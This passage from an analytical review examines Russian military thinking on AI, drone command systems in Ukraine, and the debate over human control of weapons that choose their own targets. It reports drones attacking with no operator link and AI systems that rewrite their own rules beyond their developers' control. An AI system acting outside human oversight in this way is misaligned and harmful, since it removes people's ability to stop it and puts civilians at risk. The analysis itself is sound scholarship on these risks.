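Russia can gain a speed advantage by acting faster or by disorganizing its opponent so that the opponent acts more slowly. Suppose Russia needs 20 minutes to find and hit a target and its opponent needs 15. Russia can get five minutes ahead by cutting its own time to 10 minutes or by jamming the opponent's links until the opponent needs 25. Jamming may well be easier for a country that trails in AI, especially in the initial period of war, when Russian theorists expect early blows to count most. Thomas doesn't draw this connection, since he discusses AI and disorganization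 in separate chapters, but he advises American planners to protect the networks that would link their sensors and weapons.

Jamming can also interrupt the steady flow of data that a military's own AI systems need. Friendly jamming has regularly disrupted Russian drone units in Ukraine, as Kateryna Bondar describes in CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*. The units' software now lets them reserve frequencies in advance.

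### How strong Thomas's evidence is

Thomas writes that only one article in contemporary military journals had "artificial intelligence" in its title, referring to the one by Bukharov and Polyakov. But his footnote three pages earlier cites "Air Controller with Artificial Intelligence", published in *Armeiskii Sbornik* in July 2018. He may have excluded it because it describes a single robot for directing aircraft, but he does not say so. He also missed a 2018 article on the future of AI in military affairs in the journal *Vooruzheniye i Ekonomika* (Armament and Economics). Its lead author, V. M. Burenok, does not appear in Thomas's chapter, though Puranen and Kukkola call him the leading Russian theorist of military AI.

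Thomas discusses an article on the malicious use of AI in psychological warfare at greater length than any military article on AI. The article, from the foreign-policy journal *Russia in Global Affairs*, warns of faked videos that could start a financial panic or a war. These threats are interesting but reveal little about what the army was planning.

The sourcing of Thomas's strongest quotation on AI is a more serious problem. He quotes an unnamed "2019 article" that urges Russia to concentrate on domestic systems with AI, whose development "opens unlimited prospects" for military confrontation. His footnote is just the word "Sukhankin". Sergey Sukhankin is an analyst who quoted the passage in *The Three 'Faces' of Russia's AI Strategy*, written for Eurasia Daily Monitor at the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank. He took it from the *Military-Industrial Courier* of 24 September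 2019. Nadibaidze cites an article from that issue by Aleksey Bytyev and Lyudmila Smirnova for the same argument, so they very probably wrote it. In his conclusions, Thomas attributes the words to "one Russian theorist".

Thomas also shortened the passage. Where he has an ellipsis, Sukhankin's version has a sentence warning that one kind of strategy would only widen the gap with the United States. Sukhankin calls it a "forerunner's strategy", but the Russian phrase he gives in brackets means a strategy of catching up. The article's argument was that Russia was too far behind, and too poor, to copy American programmes and should look for cheaper answers. Without the warning, this advice to a weaker power sounds like a confident programme.

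According to Sukhankin, the same authors also expected robotic and AI systems to make up more than 30 percent of American land forces by 2025. *Armeiskii Sbornik* had forecast the same share for Russia's own army by that year.

Burenok's April 2021 article in *Voennaya Mysl* is a better guide to Russian thinking than Thomas's chapter, published three months earlier. Fink (2021) summarises the article in *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare*. Burenok complains of a "fashionable tendency" to call any automated system AI. Automation follows rules that its designers foresaw, while intellectualization, the Russian term for building in AI, requires a machine that learns, adapts and decides on incomplete information. By this standard, much of what Thomas reports about digital command is only automation.

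Burenok thinks AI will be harder to build for command than for weapons, because a weapon has a narrow task while situations in war do not repeat themselves. No one can write algorithms to cover them all, so for now automation only prepares information for the commander. That is hard to square with machines' "prerogatives" in Thomas's paraphrase of Maslennikov. Burenok lists five unsolved problems:

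- gathering and structuring knowledge about political and military threats
- modelling how people reason from mixed information
- understanding natural language, including informal orders from people in mortal danger
- planning operations from data that keep changing
- learning from experience while in service

He also warns of the risk in letting a system rewrite its own rules of action.

Burenok and Maslennikov do agree on quantum computers, but probably not independently. In Fink's translation, Burenok writes that a working quantum computer would almost instantly break an enemy's military codes, and that the new machines would help to design weapons, materials and even strategies. Thomas reports nearly the same sentences from a 2019 article by Maslennikov and others. One text probably borrowed from the other, or both from a third.

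Fink adds that Russia's civilian AI sector is smaller than the American and Chinese ones, and refers readers to CNA's *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, a broad American survey of Russian projects. Thomas mainly compares Russian ambitions with one another and gives readers little sense of this gap.

### What the war changed

For two decades Russia's Defence Ministry tried to build a single automated system that would connect every sensor, headquarters and weapon. Bondar, writing for CSIS, finds that Russia no longer prioritizes this and has turned to smaller programs for particular tasks, above all managing drones. She bases this on Russian military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels. Developers on Telegram have an incentive to exaggerate their successes, but her account also includes many failures.

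The Russian army reportedly tried out the Unified Tactical-Level Control System in an exercise in 2016 and began to produce it by 2018, the year of Gerasimov's speech. Its data links were unreliable, and it worked poorly under jamming. Bondar blames the defense ministry's methods more than its technology. State institutes with a Soviet engineering culture gathered requirements on paper questionnaires, and it was unclear who owned the data. By early 2025, Russian military scholars admitted that Russia was one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in systems for controlling drones.

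The most successful Russian program is Glaz/Groza, whose developer is unknown. A drone operator puts a crosshair on a target and clicks once. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet or laptop running Groza, which calculates the range, direction and elevation for the guns. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the impact and Groza corrects the aim. According to CSIS, this cut the time between detection and impact from hours to a few minutes.

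That is a far greater improvement than Gerasimov promised, although he was probably starting from a faster system than one in which men read coordinates over a radio. The steps Bondar describes also need no AI in Burenok's sense, since Groza looks up firing tables and does arithmetic. The largest documented gain in speed therefore came from ordinary software and cheap drones, which Thomas's sources on AI had not led him to expect.

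AI has advanced furthest at the beginning of the chain. Russian specialists rate image and sound analysis at levels six to nine on a nine-level scale of technical maturity, close to or already in practical use. ERA now uses a platform for training neural networks in machine vision, which is firmer evidence of its worth than the list of fields that impressed Thomas. Text analysis is at levels one to three. This holds back forecasting and planning, since orders and reports are texts and commanders spend over 55 percent of their planning time on paperwork.

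The weakness with text may not last, because Russian companies already use language models to search and summarise documents, and developers are adapting foreign models with downloadable weights, such as Qwen and LLaMA, for military use. But the army lacks a certified version it can trust with secret data. The ministry plans for AI to forecast losses and the pace of an advance and to suggest courses of action, while the commander makes the decision.

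CSIS is probably right about where the effort has gone, but Russia still has the ambition for a larger system that Thomas described in 2021. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update* (2025) describes an attempt to create a new command system so that different forces can work together better. Putin asked for "comprehensive" systems in the same spring, and in September 2025 the ministry convened a council to design a unified system for drones.

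## Human control, law and weapons that choose targets

In the Defence Ministry's plans for headquarters, AI may suggest a course of action but the commander decides. For armed robots and drones, Russian authors disagree about how long people should keep control of the decision to shoot. Some use three terms borrowed from the West. If a human is "in the loop", the machine may find targets but a person has to approve each attack. If the human is "on the loop", the machine attacks without approval while a person watches and can stop it. If the human is "out of the loop", the machine finds, chooses and destroys targets unsupervised. A weapon is usually called autonomous if it can attack without a person's approval, even if someone is watching.

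### Who opens fire

Thomas found a clear answer to the question of who decides to open fire in a 2019 article by Dul'nev and V. V. Korablin on choosing weapons for strike robots. They treated the moment of opening fire as an unsolved problem and reported that, for the time being, only a human working by remote control could make the decision. They were describing practice at the time and did not present it as a principle.

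Other machines in the same survey fit the description. The Khishchnik, a spider-like robot the size of a large dog, looks for targets by itself but fires its heavy machine gun only on an operator's command. A command post can aim the newer Msta howitzers remotely, but the crew still confirms each shot. One exception is an anti-tank mine that the newspaper *Izvestiya* described in 2018, which is mounted on a robotic platform and searches for enemy armour. A seismic sensor picks up ground vibration and switches on an infrared detector, which finds the vehicle's heat, and the mine fires. It has a system for telling friend from foe, but the description includes no step for a person. Thomas lists the mine as an example but does not connect it to the question of control.

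The Marker, an experimental combat robot, is harder to classify. An operator designates the target. The robot then works out a route from the terrain and obstacles and picks the best of its weapons, which were to include a machine gun, a rocket launcher and kamikaze drones. Thomas calls the design "fully autonomous", apparently following a 2020 interview with Vitaliy Davydov of the Advanced Research Foundation, a state agency for high-risk military technology, which ran under the headline that "terminators" would replace live soldiers. But if a person picks every target, the Marker is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense. The main concern is the time between receiving the target and firing, since a designated soldier may have surrendered by the time the robot arrives.

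N. A. Rudianov and V. S. Khrushchev wanted to go further, and in *Voennaya Mysl* in 2019 they listed seven advantages of autonomous robots. Because the robots do without a radio link, they resist jamming far better, their range depends only on their power supply, and they lose no time exchanging messages with an operator. Operators would make fewer mistakes, and the army would need fewer of them. More robots could also work together, and the army could use them for more kinds of task.

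Thomas writes that the article contained "no discussion of problem issues". This cannot be quite right, because he has just reproduced its diagram of the scientific, organisational and legal problems of autonomous robots. He may mean that the authors named the problems without discussing them. Their case for autonomy is mainly practical, and jamming is the first reason they list.

Thomas is most alarmed by a proposal from the ministry's 3rd Central Scientific Research Institute, which the news agency Interfax reported in February 2019. The institute's experts suggested giving robots "intellectual systems" that would make decisions about group action, autonomous movement and "use of equipment according to its purposes, including weapons". Thomas concludes that the ministry "appears to support" robots that use weapons independently, which he calls "a dangerous step", but the institute's suggestion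 was not a ministry decision. In the translation he quotes, "autonomous" also describes only the movement. The experts may well have meant independent firing, but they could also have meant software that recommends a weapon to an operator.

### Thomas's warning about loss of control

Thomas sets out his own fears in a section on robots and the laws of war, starting with speed. He cites a scenario from *The Economist* in which an AI command system lines up missile strikes on airbases and aircraft carriers "at a pace that leaves no time for diplomacy", in ways its operators don't fully understand. For a battle too fast for people to follow, he takes two names from a *Wired* article by the American analyst Paul Scharre: "battlefield singularity", which he attributes to the Chinese, and "hyperwar", which some American strategists use.

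He then asks whether software could obey the laws of war, and names two requirements, necessity and proportionality, without defining them. Necessity permits only the force that a legitimate military purpose requires. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program might recognise an ammunition truck beside a clinic quite reliably, but to judge proportionality it would also have to estimate who is in the clinic and how much the truck matters to the battle that day. Thomas doubts that software can do this, and wonders whether an attacking swarm would stop when it should. He cites nobody for these doubts, though they are common in the wider debate. He also leaves out the rule of distinction, which requires attackers to tell soldiers from civilians. A weapon that chooses its own targets would have to satisfy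 that rule first.

Enemies could also hack an AI system or feed it false data. Thomas again relies on *The Economist* for this point, although he had better evidence from Russia. Earlier in the same report, he summarises a 2020 article by Dul'nev, Sychev and two others, which says an enemy could attack ground robots by planting malicious software before the robots are used, infecting them with viruses, or sending false commands, including an order to self-destruct. They proposed putting more AI on board so that the robot could protect itself as a crew would. If they were right, fear of hacking would push Russia towards making its robots more autonomous.

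On responsibility, Thomas cites a 2018 piece from the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow. The piece warned that AI systems can learn from experience and act in ways their creators never intended, which would make it difficult to decide who was to blame. The systems could also absorb the prejudices of their developers or of society, so their behaviour might differ from one country to another. Thomas asks whether liability would even matter if such a system destroyed another nation's capital.

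He recommends that the United States include these failures in its simulations and war games, while there is still time to develop ways of stopping them. This good advice doesn't depend on his reading of Russia, because American systems could fail in the same ways. Although he headed the section "How Russia is Approaching the Topic", the fears about speed, law and deception come from two Western magazines and his own reasoning. Only the point about responsibility comes from a Russian source, a non-military one.

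In a 2019 article that Thomas summarises at length, Darya Bazarkina and Yevgeny Pashentsev worried about malicious people using AI that works as they intend. They imagined attackers turning commercial self-driving vehicles into bombs, or setting off nuclear devices in several countries at once with no person directly involved. They also wrote of "prognostic weapons", which would predict unrest or an election result so that someone could change it. They wanted researchers to use AI to warn society of such threats. The article shows that Russian scholars were thinking about AI and catastrophe, but it offers little support for the fear that a commander will lose control of his own robots.

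### Would Russia accept limits?

Thomas concludes that Russia's military leaders "do not want to be limited" in using robots and that the country's leaders have been quick to ignore talk of restricting "killer robots". His evidence that Russia opposed an international ban is one *Moscow Times* report from August 2018, based on the newspaper *Kommersant*.

Later events support him on the diplomacy. Russia continued to resist binding rules in the UN talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. After 13 years of discussion, governments there agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting rules (*The Science Diplomat*, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to produce a text, and the governments left open whether it will be binding. The United States was also reluctant and had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement. A second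 CSIS study, Bondar's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026), contrasts Russian officials' preference for minimal restrictions with China's repeated calls for limits on fully autonomous weapons. Russia's draft AI law, published in March 2026, exempts defence and security altogether.

Several studies suggest, however, that Russia intended to restrain its own forces even while opposing a treaty. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Russia* (2020), published five months before *Russian Robotics*, calls keeping a human in the loop the standard approach in Russian work on unmanned systems. The ministry was still debating fully autonomous operations, and its research institutes expected the operator's role to keep shrinking. At that year's Army exhibition, a Russian firm showed systems that could identify hostile drones on their own but seemed to need a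 person to approve the attack.

Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, reports the ministry's view that the final decision always belongs to the human commander. Some of the ministry's researchers supported this view by arguing that a neural network trained on manuals and experts' knowledge would miss the risky or inventive solution that a commander might draw from a lifetime's experience. But Bendett doubts that people can keep making correct decisions as combat speeds up, and he notes that some Russian experts expect machines to take over completely.

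The ministry also made a written commitment to human control in the AI concept it adopted in July 2022 and made public at the United Nations in March 2023. According to Bendett, the commitment covers "many aspects" of military AI. CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia’s Confrontation with the West* (2024) finds that Russian military thinkers want humans "firmly in the loop" in the near term but expect technology to replace them eventually.

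These findings agree, but they are not independent. Bendett also wrote the CNAS report, and he belongs to the CNA programme that produced the 2020 study. All three rely heavily on public statements and military writing, so they are better evidence of what Russian officers say than of what the army would do under pressure.

Colonel of Justice E. A. Glukhov, a Russian military lawyer, made the most detailed case for limits in an August 2022 article in *Voennaya Mysl*. CNA's *Translations of Russian Military Journal Articles on War, AI, and Autonomy* (2022) includes it in full. He found that neither Russian nor international law requires a person to take part when a robot kills. He thought this dangerous, partly because nobody can be punished without a rule to break. The Russian constitution forbids holding people responsible for acts that were not offences at the time.

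Glukhov proposed that the law should:

- list the decisions that only a person may make, and the weapons too deadly to be given AI
- say when a machine may fire without approval, for example at a missile approaching a command post
- make a machine stop when it meets a white flag, raised hands, a wounded soldier or a non-combatant
- protect an operator who rejects the machine's advice
- divide responsibility between the state, the commanders and the manufacturer

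He saw that a human in the loop could become a formality. An operator who presses whatever button the AI recommends would be "Pavlov's dog, but only with a weapon". He also found a gap that his own rules might not close. If a machine rewrites its program as it learns, the developer is no longer responsible for the result, and the user cannot fully control behaviour he doesn't know about.

Glukhov's article is evidence against the idea that Russian officers ignored the problem, and he shares Thomas's worry about responsibility. But it is a proposal in a journal, and he wanted rules because he could find none. He does not mention the ministry's concept, perhaps because it was only weeks old and not yet public. He wanted Russia to regulate military AI, not give it up, and wrote that the state that wins the AI race may gain an undeniable military advantage.

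### Autonomy in Russian drones

Bondar's April 2026 study lets readers compare these statements with the weapons Russia has used in Ukraine. She uses Russian sources, Ukrainian examinations of captured drones, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers. The amount of human control varies from drone to drone.

| Drone | Who chooses the target | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Lancet | An operator, from a reconnaissance drone's video | Refines the final approach |
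| Molniya | An operator, who locks on to it | Follows the target if the signal fails |
| V2U | Probably the drone | Navigates, searches, selects and attacks |

The Lancet, an expensive attack drone, has a human in the loop. A reconnaissance drone sends video to a ground station, where the target is selected and passed, along with the target's coordinates, to the Lancet. One operator said that for the last part of the flight he could switch on an AI feature that "takes over and does the job". Ukrainian specialists who watched a video of a Lancet striking a fast naval drone thought a person was probably still steering the Lancet.

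The much cheaper Molniya is more typical of the war. In September 2025 Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. The Molniya's operator picks a target, and the software then follows a moving patch of contrast in the camera's picture. The software can't distinguish a tank from an ambulance. If jamming cuts the link, the drone still completes the attack on the target the operator chose, and nobody can call it off. Every version in mass production has this function.

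Bondar concludes that the V2U is "likely" fully autonomous. It carries an Nvidia computer and a neural network that can pick out vehicles, infrastructure and human activity. The V2Us that Ukraine recovered in June and July 2025 had mobile-phone modems, through which an operator could have reached them. Those recovered in October and November had no modem or other link. A drone without a link could still be flying to a place chosen before launch, as a cruise missile does, but then it would have little use for target-searching software.

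Her most disturbing example is weaker evidence. In May 2025, according to Ukrainian reports, seven V2Us left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled, and attacked. She treats the attack as autonomous. But it happened before the recovery of the first drones she describes, which still had modems, so an operator may have intervened. She is more cautious about the markings on the drones' wings, saying she only infers that they may help the drones recognise one another and fly as a group.

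Manufacturers' claims about these weapons are unreliable. The Russian drone company Kronshtadt had advertised swarms since 2021, but Bondar found no sign that it had ever fielded one, and by August 2025 the company was reportedly heading for bankruptcy. Thomas relied on similar announcements for his account of the Marker.

On balance, the study supports Thomas's view that Russia would not hold back from weapons that choose their own targets. CNAS had expected humans to stay firmly in the loop in the near term, but about 18 months later Ukraine was recovering drones that no human could contact. The human-in-the-loop studies still describe the Lancet well, and the Molniya until its operator locks on to a target.

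Thomas was less accurate about the cause. He feared machines that would outpace human thought, but Russia seems to have removed the operator from the V2U mainly because Ukraine was jamming the link. Rudianov and Khrushchev had put resistance to jamming first among the advantages of autonomy in 2019. A Molniya would not respond to Glukhov's white flag, because it follows contrast and cannot identify objects. Bondar mentions no rule that would make a V2U stop, and without a modem it could not receive an operator's order to do so.
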